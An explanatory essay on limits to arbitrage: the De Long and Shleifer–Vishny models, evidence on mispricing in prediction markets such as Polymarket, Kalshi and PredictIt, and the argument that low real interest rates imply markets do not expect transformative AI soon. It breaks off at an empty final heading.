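# Limits to arbitrage: why markets may misprice AGI and prediction markets err

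## How arbitrage corrects prices, and why it can fail

Arbitrage is trading against a wrong price to profit when the price corrects. In the textbook version, a trader buys something where it is cheap, sells the same thing where it is expensive and keeps the difference, using no capital and taking no risk. Economists use "limits to arbitrage" to mean the costs, risks and shortages of capital that stop informed traders from fully correcting a wrong price. Much of the theory grew out of puzzles about the stock market, but it applies to any forecast based on a price. For example, some people argue that low real interest rates (rates after inflation) show that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is not near. The odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can also be read as forecasts. How far to trust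 such forecasts depends on what stops traders from correcting wrong prices.

According to the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) traces the supporting argument to Milton Friedman in 1953 and Eugene Fama in 1965. In this argument, when investors with mistaken beliefs push a price too high, rational investors sell to them, and when they push it too low, rational investors buy. This trading drives the price back toward fundamental value, which is what the asset's future payments are worth. The mistaken investors lose money because they buy high and sell low, and they eventually disappear from the market.

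Theorists of limited arbitrage argue that someone who knows a price is wrong may still be unable to profit from it. People often assume otherwise, as the economist William Easterly did when he reasoned that nobody can predict a crash, because anyone who could would beat the market. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (The Baseline Scenario, 2009) quotes his argument and disagrees with it.

### A hedged trade that can still lose money

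*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a trade that is as close to textbook arbitrage as real markets allow. Two futures contracts, one traded in London and the other in Frankfurt, are each for delivery of German government bonds (Bunds) with a face value of DM250,000. Suppose the contracts are identical, but the London contract sells for DM240,000 and the Frankfurt contract for DM245,000. An arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. On delivery day, the arbitrageur uses the bonds received from the London contract to settle the Frankfurt one, so a profit of DM5,000 looks certain.

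The exchanges, however, require good-faith deposits of DM3,000 and DM3,500, and the arbitrageur doesn't receive the DM5,000 on the first day. If both prices soon converge to DM242,500, each exchange pays the arbitrageur DM2,500 and returns the deposit. But Frankfurt's price may instead rise to DM250,000 while London's doesn't change. The Frankfurt exchange then demands DM5,000 immediately, more than three-quarters of the cash the arbitrageur first put up. An arbitrageur with enough cash can pay and still profit in the end, but one without it has to close the position at a loss, even though the bet was right. The real contracts are even harder to arbitrage because their trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms differ.

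A price error can grow before it shrinks, and a trader betting against it can run out of money in the meantime. "Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets" (1990) models how the error can grow, and "The Limits of Arbitrage" (1997) adds the risk that the trader runs out of money.

### Noise-trader risk

De Long and colleagues imagine an economy with two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, every period forever. Anyone can convert a unit of the safe asset into a unit of consumption goods, or back, at any time, so its price is always 1. The unsafe asset exists in a fixed quantity, and its owners can cash out only by selling it to someone else. Because it pays the same dividend, it should also cost 1.

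People in this economy live for two periods. They buy assets when young and sell everything when old to the next generation, and they all dislike risk. Some are noise traders, who trade on a mistaken belief as if it were information. They misjudge the unsafe asset's next price by an amount m, which shifts unpredictably from one generation to the next. The others are fully rational, and they even know how wrong the noise traders are today. They cannot know how wrong the next generation of noise traders will be, and that generation will help to set the price at which they must sell. Each trader therefore buys more of the unsafe asset when the expected gain is larger, and less when the resale price is more variable. The price that clears the market is:

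p = 1 + μ(m − M)/(1 + r) + μM/r − 2γμ²v/(r(1 + r)²)

Here μ is the share of noise traders, M is their average error, v is the variance of the error and γ measures how much everyone dislikes risk. The 1 is the fundamental value. The term μ(m − M)/(1 + r) raises the price when today's noise traders are more bullish than usual and lowers it when they are less bullish. The term μM/r keeps the price high if noise traders are optimistic on average. The last term, which the authors call "the heart of the model", is subtracted to compensate holders for the risk that the next noise traders will turn bearish.

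Suppose half the traders are noise traders whose errors average 0 with a variance of 0.01, risk aversion is 1, and the dividend is 0.05. The bias term is then zero, the mood term averages out, and the resale price has a standard deviation of about 0.048. Holders require an extra 0.0045 per period to bear that risk, and a permanent stream of 0.0045 at an interest rate of 5% is worth about 0.09. The price therefore averages about 0.91 for an asset worth 1, even though the dividend is certain, the noise traders are right on average, and half the market knows exactly what the asset is worth. The rational traders don't buy more because the extra gain they expect is only about a tenth the size of the typical swing in price.

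The model also bears on Friedman's claim that mistaken traders lose money and vanish. Noise traders who are bullish on average hold more of the unsafe asset than rational traders do, so they collect more of the extra return it pays. Their unpredictability also helps them, because it deters rational traders from betting heavily against them. However, their own buying raises the price and lowers the return, and they time their purchases badly, buying most when other noise traders are buying too. If they are moderately bullish, and if risk aversion or the variance of their error is large enough, they earn more than rational traders on average.

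Noise traders earn more only under some conditions. With the numbers above, they cannot do so at any degree of bullishness; risk aversion would have to be about 22 instead of 1. Even when they do earn more, they take risks that leave them worse off in expected utility, and De Long and colleagues concede that in the long run most of them might end up poor while a few became very rich. Friedman's argument therefore does not always hold, but the model does not show that foolish traders generally prosper.

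The model depends heavily on traders having short lives. An immortal trader could sell the safe asset short for 1, buy the unsafe one for 0.91, keep the difference and use the dividends from the unsafe asset to pay those owed on the safe one for ever. "Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets" defends the assumption as a stand-in for institutions that make long-lived people care about short-run results, such as reviews of pension fund managers every three years. On this account, noise-trader risk matters when mistaken beliefs last at least about as long as arbitrageurs can wait.

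The model's best real example is the closed-end fund, a company that holds listed shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Anyone can look up what its portfolio is worth, yet such funds have often sold for much less. In 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel recommended buying them at discounts of 20 to 30%, but warned that the discount might widen. In the model, that risk is one reason the discount exists.

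### Other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny attribute the limits of arbitrage to arbitrageurs' reliance on clients instead of their short horizons. They point out that the people who understand a mispricing are mostly specialists investing money for clients who do not understand the trade.

Their model has three periods and one asset, worth V. In period 3 everybody learns V and the price equals it, so a bet on the asset carries no long-run risk. Before that, pessimistic noise traders depress the price by a shock S and arbitrage funds buy the asset, so the price is V − S plus the amount the funds invest. In period 2 the noise traders either lose their pessimism or become more pessimistic. Clients see only the funds' returns and add or withdraw money accordingly, which they call performance-based arbitrage. A number, a, measures how strongly clients react. A fund with all its money in the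 asset begins period 2 with its old capital multiplied by (a × gross return + 1 − a). After a loss, the fund's capital falls by just the loss if a is 1, but clients also withdraw money if a is above 1.

The paper's example sets V at 1, the funds' capital at 0.2, the shocks at 0.3 and then 0.4, and a at 1.2. In period 1 the funds invest everything, the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90, and they hold 0.222 units. Then pessimism deepens. The price falls to 0.76, the funds' capital shrinks to 0.164, and their holdings fall to 0.214 units. The funds are selling even though the asset now offers a sure gain of 31%, up from 11%. If they had been able to restore their capital to 0.2, the price would have been 0.80.

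The forced selling in this example is small. If clients withdrew nothing (a = 1), the price would still fall to 0.77. Most of the damage comes from capital that the funds lost and could not replace, and withdrawals add less than a cent. But withdrawals also make the price more sensitive to pessimism. At this point, each further 0.01 of pessimism lowers the price by nearly 0.014.

The result also depends on the funds not expecting trouble. If they put the chance of deepening pessimism above 35%, they keep some cash back in period 1. At 50%, they invest only 0.174 in that period, and the price is 0.87 instead of 0.90. They then buy as the price falls in period 2, so it drops to 0.78 instead of 0.76. Their caution makes the crash smaller, but it also leaves the price further from the true value in period 1, before anyone has lost money.

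Only the noise traders in this model are acting foolishly. A client who sees a loss cannot tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so it is reasonable to withdraw the money. "The Limits of Arbitrage" gives the shares of American commercial banks in 1990–91 as a real example. Value investors bought heavily as the shares fell. The shares kept falling, many of these investors lost most of the money they managed, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. Bank shares earned very high returns afterwards, but many of the funds did not survive long enough to benefit. The episode fits the model well, though the paper gives no figures that would separate the effect of forced selling from that of bad news about banks.

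### Where errors should last

The two models differ on which errors survive. In the 1990 model, noise traders' mistakes survive only if they move the whole market. Mistakes about single stocks would be corrected, because many diversified investors could each take a small position against them. Shleifer and Vishny think it is implausible that arbitrage is done by many small, diversified investors. In their model, arbitrageurs are specialists with much of their money in a few trades, so the risk peculiar to one asset also deters them, and mistakes about single stocks can survive.

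From this they predict that arbitrage should work well in bonds, where future payments are nearly certain and relative values can be calculated, and in currencies when a central bank is visibly defending an artificial rate. It should work less well in shares, whose value is hard to establish and takes a long time to become clear. Their example is buying "value" stocks, those with low prices relative to earnings or assets. Over one year this strategy beat the S&P 500 index only about 60% of the time, though it did so much more reliably over five years. A manager whose reputation depends on the next year or two may sensibly refuse such a bet. Wrong prices should therefore last longest where they are volatile, where the true value becomes clear slowly and where few people understand the trade. A betting contract that ties up the stake for years has some of these features, and so does a bet on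 long-term interest rates.

Bonds may be more prone to mispricing than the 1997 paper implies. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, describes what happened after Britain told pension funds to value their liabilities using the yields on long-term inflation-linked government bonds. The funds bought those bonds in bulk. In late 2003 the bonds maturing in 2016 and 2035 had about the same yield, but by January 2006 the 2035 bond yielded 0.49 percentage points less. Gromb and Vayanos find it hard to explain the gap by expectations about the economy after 2016, and the pension funds' buying seems the simpler explanation.

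### Objections and replies

Loewenstein and Willard (2006), in *The limits of investor behavior*, criticize the 1990 model for letting traders borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate and for letting the price of an asset that always pays a dividend fall below zero. If the model rules out negative prices and caps borrowing, or lets the interest rate adjust, the two assets sell for the same price again. Loewenstein said in the University of Maryland's Smith School's *Limits of Investor behavior* (2007) that the model "makes economically unreasonable assumptions". Gromb and Vayanos accept that the result may not be robust, but maintain that unpredictable demand is still an obstacle to arbitrage. That seems right, so the figure of 0.91 should be treated as an illustration of the mechanism, not as an estimate.

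Identical claims do sometimes sell at different prices. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com floated a small part of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, and promised its own shareholders 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share later that year. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. It closed at $81.81, which implied that the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion. Gromb and Vayanos report that the anomaly lasted about two months. To correct it, traders had to borrow Palm shares and sell them. The main obstacle was the high fee for borrowing the shares, so neither model is needed to explain the anomaly.

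A more practical objection is that fresh capital should arrive, since some investors are patient, some are diversified, and the total sum available for arbitrage is huge. Shleifer and Vishny grant that enough new money would undo their result. But they reply that after a very large shock most of the specialists in a market have already committed their funds, and that outsiders lack the experience and reputation to raise money for a trade they have never done. In *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025) used the portfolios of institutional investors in American shares to estimate how much more aggressively investors trade a stock when others who hold it become less responsive to its price. In this large and closely watched market, the reaction offsets about two-thirds of the lost responsiveness. A second test, meant to capture the arrival of new investors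 as well, gave much the same answer. Haddad and colleagues list limits to arbitrage among the possible reasons the remaining third is not offset, alongside the cost of information and the mandates that restrict what funds may do.

A loss doesn't always force a fund to sell, because clients withdraw with a lag and a fund with several positions can withstand a loss on one of them. Contracts can also forbid early withdrawal, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that such contracts are uncommon because they leave investors stuck with a bad manager. In 1993, closed-end funds held about $20 billion of American shares, against $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. Lenders can act faster than clients, since they want repayment as soon as the collateral shrinks. A boss who doubts a trader may close a losing position without any client asking, and managers who fear withdrawals may sell before they come.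 This reasoning is sensible, but the paper contains little data on how often funds behave this way.

The best-supported objection is that pricing errors shrink once investors know about them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Profits from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. Statistical flukes can explain at most the 26%, so McLean and Pontiff attribute at least 32 percentage points of the decline to investors who had learned from the research. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) looked at about 200 such strategies. Through 2005, the median strategy earned 0.48% a month across all stocks. After 2005, it earned 0.07% a month among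 roughly the 3,000 largest companies, and even small trading costs would have eliminated that profit. Chen and Welch conclude that public stock markets were "very efficient".

Shleifer and Vishny expected profits to shrink as more investors came to understand an anomaly, but only slowly, especially where returns are noisy and take years to appear. Consistent with their argument, McLean and Pontiff found that more of the profit remained in stocks that are hard to trade and have a lot of stock-specific risk. In *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026), the stocks ranked highest by a trading signal built from images of price charts outperform those ranked lowest by 42% a year among the smallest companies and by 5% among the largest, although one of the paper's measures of trading difficulty, based on short-selling, shows the opposite pattern. All these strategies could be repeated every month over decades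 of data, so investors had a record to learn from and clients had a benchmark for judging managers. Shleifer and Vishny say their account fits new and difficult opportunities better than familiar ones, and the studies of fading anomalies do not test it on the new and difficult kind.

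## Prediction markets: how much of their error comes from costly arbitrage

A YES share in a prediction market pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share pays the reverse. A trader who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying a YES share for 60 cents. Traders buy YES if they think the event is more likely than the price implies and NO if they think it is less likely, so the price should end up near what they collectively believe. That is why most people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

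Even in a market without frictions, a price only approximates traders' average belief. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders bet everything they have on the side they prefer. In that model, a price of 60 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 36% to 84%. In other models, where bettors are more cautious and disagree symmetrically, the price equals the average belief.

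Prediction markets are a good place to study pricing errors because every contract eventually pays $1 or nothing. Researchers can collect thousands of contracts that cost 60 cents and count how many paid. If the share differs much from 60%, traders may be biased, for example because they overrate unlikely events. Or some traders may know the price is wrong but would not profit enough from correcting it. Both can be true, since bias can create an error that is then too costly to correct. But if the cost of waiting for payment keeps traders from correcting errors, the errors should be larger on contracts that take longer to pay, and smaller where traders can get their money out early.

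### The cost of waiting

In 2025 Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, offered a contract called "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" For months, NO shares cost about 96 cents, which implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming if read as a probability. But a trader who bought $1,000 of NO shares would have earned only about 4.2%, and would have had to leave the money on the platform for most of the year. This capital lock-up gives even traders who are certain of the outcome a reason not to pay 99 cents.

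Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use this example to introduce a pricing rule. The price equals the probability of the event multiplied by a discount factor, D, which falls as the wait for payment grows. The settlement discount is the amount by which a near-certain contract trades below $1 because of the wait.

To estimate the discount, they looked for Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and dropped those that later reversed sharply. For each length of time until settlement, they used the highest prices, reasoning that these contained the least doubt about the outcome. They then tested whether the discount could explain why shares priced at 90 cents or more tended to pay out more than their price implied. This gap widened by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days until settlement. Correcting for a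 discount averaging 3.1% a year removed 48% of that widening, and correcting for one averaging 6.9% removed 88%.

The result held when Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to others. But they dropped contracts that reversed, which removed favorites that went on to lose and makes the remaining favorites look underpriced. Distant contracts have more time to reverse, so dropping reversals may have produced some of the pattern they attribute to the discount.

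Correcting for the discount also does little to improve overall accuracy. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In a wider sample that included cheaper shares, the correction improved the score of contracts more than 180 days from settlement only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Lock-up seems to explain much of the underpricing of near-certain outcomes that are far from settlement, but most of the error in long-range forecasts comes from ordinary uncertainty about the future.

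### The range of prices that nobody corrects

The pricing rule cannot hold for both YES and NO shares, because one dollar of collateral always creates one of each, so their prices add up to about $1. If the need to lock up money keeps NO down at 96 cents, it also keeps YES up at 4 cents, even when the event is impossible. The two sides therefore have different break-even points, with a gap between them.

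Suppose a trader knows that an event's true probability is q. The trader doesn't mind risk, plans to hold until settlement, and values a dollar paid at settlement at D today. Buying YES at price P is worthwhile only if P is below qD. Buying NO costs 1 − P, so it is worthwhile only if 1 − P is below (1 − q)D, meaning P is above qD + (1 − D). Between those two prices, the trader does better not to trade and so leaves the price uncorrected. This range is 1 − D wide, whatever the true probability.

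If traders require a return of 8% a year, D for a contract that pays in five years is 1/1.08⁵, or 0.68, and the band is 32 points wide. The band runs from 34 to 66 cents for an event with a true probability of 50%, and from 7 to 39 cents for one with a true probability of 10%. In the second case, the price could be almost four times the true probability without giving an informed trader a reason to bet against it.

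| Wait until payment | Band if traders require 4% a year | Band if traders require 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 1 year | 4 points | 7 points |
| 3 years | 11 points | 21 points |
| 5 years | 18 points | 32 points |
| 10 years | 32 points | 54 points |

The 8% is an assumption. The average discounts that Gebele and Matthes estimated would give a five-year band of 14 to 28 points, although they mostly studied much shorter contracts. Fees and risk aversion widen the band, while interest on the locked money, which the federally regulated American exchange Kalshi pays, narrows it. Near-certain prices stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. A trader might also trade inside the band, hoping to sell early, but the profit would then depend on the resale price, which exposes the trader to the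 noise-trader risk of the 1990 model. A price inside the band may be right, but informed traders have little reason to correct it if it is wrong.

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, an undated listing for a real-money contract in a cryptocurrency wallet, shows a 44% chance before 2030, 26% before 2028 and 15% before 2027. At the 44-cent price, traders who had to wait three years and required a return of 8% a year would buy YES only if they put the probability above about 55%, and NO only if they put it below about 29%. The upper limit is somewhat lower because a YES share could pay before the deadline. If it paid halfway through on average, the limit would be about 49%. NO buyers have to wait until the end.

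The 44% may also differ from the probability of AGI because the contract depends on an announcement. It pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by December 31, 2029, and Solflare names OpenAI as the source for the outcome. OpenAI could announce AGI early for commercial reasons, avoid the word, or be beaten to it by another company. AI questions that settle quickly can attract substantial money. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reported bets of nearly $10 million on the release of a single OpenAI model.

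### Letting traders out early

Polymarket is close to a natural experiment because it lets traders turn some positions into cash before settlement but not others. Take an election with three candidates, A, B and C. A trader who holds one NO share on A and one on B will receive $1 if A wins, $1 if B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar in cash plus a YES share on C would pay the same. Polymarket lets the trader immediately swap the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share, but it doesn't allow the reverse swap. If one YES share on each of the three candidates costs 97 cents in total, a trader can buy the set and be sure of receiving $1, but only after settlement.

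Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, rebuilt Polymarket's order books for a sample of hours in April and May 2026 and looked for moments when prices broke these payoff rules by enough to cover fees. They found 2,098 such episodes in the direction that Polymarket's conversion doesn't support and 36 in the direction it does. In a sample from before Polymarket offered conversion, the two directions had similar numbers of episodes. The older market also worked differently and was much smaller, so the change over time is weaker evidence than the imbalance in 2026.

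They also traced the profits traders made from such errors, using 259 million trades in events listed up to the end of 2025 and the smaller, older sample. Traders earned about $1.086 million through conversion and about $32,000 by assembling complete sets and waiting for settlement. Competition seems to have reduced the profits. The median conversion earned about $1 until mid-2024 and about 8 cents by early 2026.

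The profit figures depend on strict definitions. Gebele and colleagues counted a conversion only if the trader had bought the shares within about ten seconds beforehand, and a complete set only if the trader had built it within ten minutes. In an earlier study, Saguillo and colleagues used looser criteria and estimated $29 million in profit from trades across linked outcomes. About half of the profit from waiting on the newer market came from sets of NO shares that the traders could have converted, so lock-up can't have been their only consideration. The imbalance of 2,098 to 36 is the more convincing result, because the comparison holds the market, the weeks and the kind of error constant. However, it concerns whether related prices are consistent with one another, and consistent prices can still be a bad forecast.

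### Limits on how much one person can bet

PredictIt, an American political exchange, limits each trader to $850 per contract. Such a cap resembles the shortage of capital in the 1997 model, except that a rule keeps the money out. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the 2024 presidential election in the last month of the campaign, using trading data that Kalshi supplied.

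| Forecaster | Average Brier score, national race |
|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 |
| Betfair exchange | 0.176 |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 |
| PredictIt ($850 cap) | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin (poll model) | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight (poll model) | 0.252 |
| The Economist (poll model) | 0.252 |

PredictIt, the capped exchange, did worse than every uncapped exchange and better than every poll model, but this is a single election. Donald Trump's average chance of winning was 53% on PredictIt, 57 to 60% on the uncapped exchanges, and 50 to 51% in the poll models. Because Trump won, the ranking follows how high each forecast was. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have put the poll models first and Polymarket last. The battleground states add little evidence, because Trump won all seven. In the two that PredictIt covered, its score was 0.193 against Kalshi's 0.182,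 and in two Senate races the exchanges scored almost the same.

The effect of a cap is easier to see when the outcome is hardly in doubt. In 2020, contracts were still priced as if Trump had a chance after he had lost. Having money tied up until the contracts paid out explains little of this, since at 8% a year, waiting from election day to the inauguration justifies a discount of less than 2 cents. The cap matters more, because a trader who put the maximum $850 into winning shares at 90 cents would make only $94 before fees, a small reward for correcting a national election market. Crane and Strumpf report a study of that year's prices in which a trader following FiveThirtyEight's model could have beaten PredictIt only on near-certain contracts. They attribute that profit to PredictIt's fees and limits, which kept those contracts below $1, rather than to better forecasting by the model.

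### Errors that waiting does not explain

On Kalshi, cheap contracts are a bad buy even when they are about to settle. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains. Horse-race betting has long shown the same pattern, which economists call the favorite-longshot bias. Tying up a dollar for ten days at 8% a year costs about 0.2 cents, and the bias was present even in the final trades, so the cost of tying up money probably explains little of it.

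Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the pattern in a model only by assuming that traders overrate small probabilities, though not necessarily by much. In their preferred version, the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so an event with a 5% chance seems to have about a 9% chance. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) found a related bias across 41.6 million Kalshi trades. People bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO, and the professionals who quote prices profit from their losses.

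Bias explains where this error comes from, but not why other traders don't correct it. On contracts costing 50 cents or more, people who posted offers and waited for someone to accept them earned 2.6% on average, often within days. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the markets were too small to interest professionals, that traders didn't know about the pattern, and that the returns were too risky, with a standard deviation of 33%. Risk is the least persuasive reason, because a trader who divided the same money among 100 unrelated contracts would cut the standard deviation to about 3.3%. Size is more plausible, since the median contract attracted less than $9,000 in total. But the bias was nearly as strong in the busiest fifth of markets as in most of the others, so small size probably isn't the whole explanation.

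Position limits may have contributed to the bias. In 2024, Kalshi told its regulator that it would replace fixed limits on a list of contracts, such as $25,000 per member, with softer "accountability levels" no earlier than November 27. The bias was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024, which could reflect looser limits or more experienced traders.

Prices for what looks like the same event also differ between platforms. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) matched contracts across ten platforms and found typical gaps of 2 to 4% after trading costs, even in the most actively traded pairs. Lock-up contributes to these gaps, because a trader who buys YES on one platform and NO on another has to hold both until they settle. But some gaps reflect correct prices for different events, because the platforms settle their contracts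 by different rules. In 2024, Polymarket's presidential contract depended on which candidate the news networks declared the winner, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. Before election night their prices differed by about 3 cents on average. If the networks had declared Trump the loser and he had taken office anyway, a trader with YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would have lost both bets. Kalshi also settled its contract on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket used LaGuardia Airport.

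### The case that a few good traders are enough

Many economists think that frictions and biased crowds matter less than they seem to, because a small group of active, profit-seeking traders sets the price. Crane and Strumpf tested this idea on Kalshi's 2024 election markets. The traders there were not representative of the electorate, since 86% were men and half were under 30. Those who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56% of what they staked. But traders with more than 5,000 trades, only 0.2% of users, accounted for 79% of the volume and earned a small profit. Among traders with more than 100 trades, the side they took was unrelated to how their neighborhoods voted.

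PredictIt's data from 2016 suggest that the partisan gap is wider when a cap keeps such traders' positions small. Registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, a wider gap than the one on Kalshi. A separate study of prediction-market returns from 1880 to 2025 by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, which Crane and Strumpf cite, found no sign that markets overpriced candidates of either the left or the right.

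This is good evidence that a market's price can avoid political bias even when most of its traders lean the same way. It is weaker evidence that the price is right, since traders can ignore their politics and still misjudge an election. The group also has to find a market worth its time. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts opened six days before the election and drew only $236,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's model beat the market on those races, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.241. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that a sample this small could reflect one bad week.

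The presidential contract, by contrast, offered heavy traders a huge market and a short wait. Kalshi listed it in October 2024 and the inauguration was in January, so at a required annual return of 8%, the no-correction band, within which traders have no reason to correct an error, was never wider than about 2 points. For equally skilled traders who wanted the same return on a five-year contract, the band would be 32 points wide.

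## The case that interest rates would reveal an approaching AGI

Government bonds avoid some of the problems of a five-year betting contract. They pay interest, their owner can sell them on any working day, and some run for 30 or even 50 years. In a January 2023 essay, the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prices of these bonds already reflect a forecast about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did or leads to human extinction. If investors expected either outcome, they argued, long-term real interest rates would be high. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%. So either transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades, or the market was badly wrong.

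### Why riches and extinction would both raise rates

The argument starts from an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of people's consumption, both over the same period. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, either because they are impatient or because they may not live to see it. The term σ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If σ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar half as much.

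People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because a dollar will mean less to them then than it does now. They would rather borrow against their future income. If enough people think this way, there is less money to lend and more demand for it, so interest rates rise.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates through ρ. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise their incomes will stay the same. Someone who lends $10 has only a 50% chance of being alive to enjoy the repayment, so they will want $20 back, an interest rate of 100%.

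Chow and colleagues illustrated the equation with ρ at 1% and σ at 1. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knows that AI will raise growth to 30% a year, the rate is 31%. Real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data they studied.

The paper offers some evidence that interest rates would rise if people expected either faster growth or extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years, though the paper acknowledges that these periods overlap and that correlation does not prove causation. It found almost no direct evidence on extinction, so it relies on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the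 gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

### What short timelines would do to the 30-year rate

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also built a model with probabilities. They took these from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. In the model, the chance of transformative AI is 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year until 2036 and 4% a year until 2052. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year.

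The model gives a real rate of 2.8% assuming no chance of transformative AI, and a 30-year rate of 5.9% using Cotra's probabilities. Even 2.8% is well above the actual rate of 1.6%. Simple models like this one commonly overestimate real rates, so Chow and colleagues rely mainly on the difference of about three percentage points between the two estimates.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
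|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's probabilities) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

A short calculation shows where the three points come from. Under Cotra's probabilities, there is a 37% chance that transformative AI does not arrive within 30 years. If it does arrive, a bond's final payment will probably be worth little to its owner, who will be either dead or very rich. A payment that matters only 37% of the time has to earn about 3.4 extra percentage points of interest a year over 30 years to be worth buying, which is close to the model's answer. Because the payment would probably be worth little in either case, the danger of the technology hardly affects the result. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

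Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within about ten years. Their evidence against slower timelines is weaker. A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise real rates by only 1.1 percentage points, which could easily get lost among other movements. The 30-year real rate had risen by two points during 2022 alone, which they attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

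They also considered the objection that AI might enrich only a few people, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. They replied that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would largely determine the interest rate. They added that growth of 30% a year would be impossible unless the whole economy benefited.

### Why bonds, and why trust them

Interest rates are easier to interpret than share prices because, in this theory, the prospect of either safe or deadly AI pushes them up. Shares in an AI company are worthless if AI kills everyone, so a rising share price can at most show optimism about safe AI. Even if AI is safe, the company that builds transformative AI might not be listed on any exchange. It also might not keep the profits, since a government could seize them or the company could have promised to give them away. Faster growth raises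 both profits and interest rates, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. If each extra point of growth adds more than a point to interest rates, average share prices fall.

The case for trusting the bond market rests mainly on the efficient market hypothesis. Chow and colleagues treated it as a reasonable starting assumption and supported it with the link between real rates and later growth, and with anecdotes of prices reflecting information early. In 1954, for example, shares of lithium producers rose by 461% after American hydrogen bomb tests, while shares of companies producing other radioactive metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian inferred that the bombs contained lithium, a fact that was secret at the time. Such stories show that prices can contain private information, but people remember the successes, and none of these stories involves a forecast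 decades ahead.

Their other reason is the money at stake, which they estimated at $1 trillion in US government bonds alone:

- Private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, with an average duration of about 4. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one point.
- If yields rose by three points, the bonds would therefore lose about 12% of their value, or $2.04 trillion.
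- Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of this sensitivity. If only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and colleagues rounded down.

Bondholders as a group would lose the $1 trillion if the market came to expect transformative AI. Traders who foresaw this could earn only part of that sum, because their own bets would push yields up before they had finished placing them. Chow and colleagues thought it unlikely that skilled investors would ignore so much money, but they accepted that limits to arbitrage might be keeping the market from anticipating transformative AI.

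### What the academic version adds and concedes

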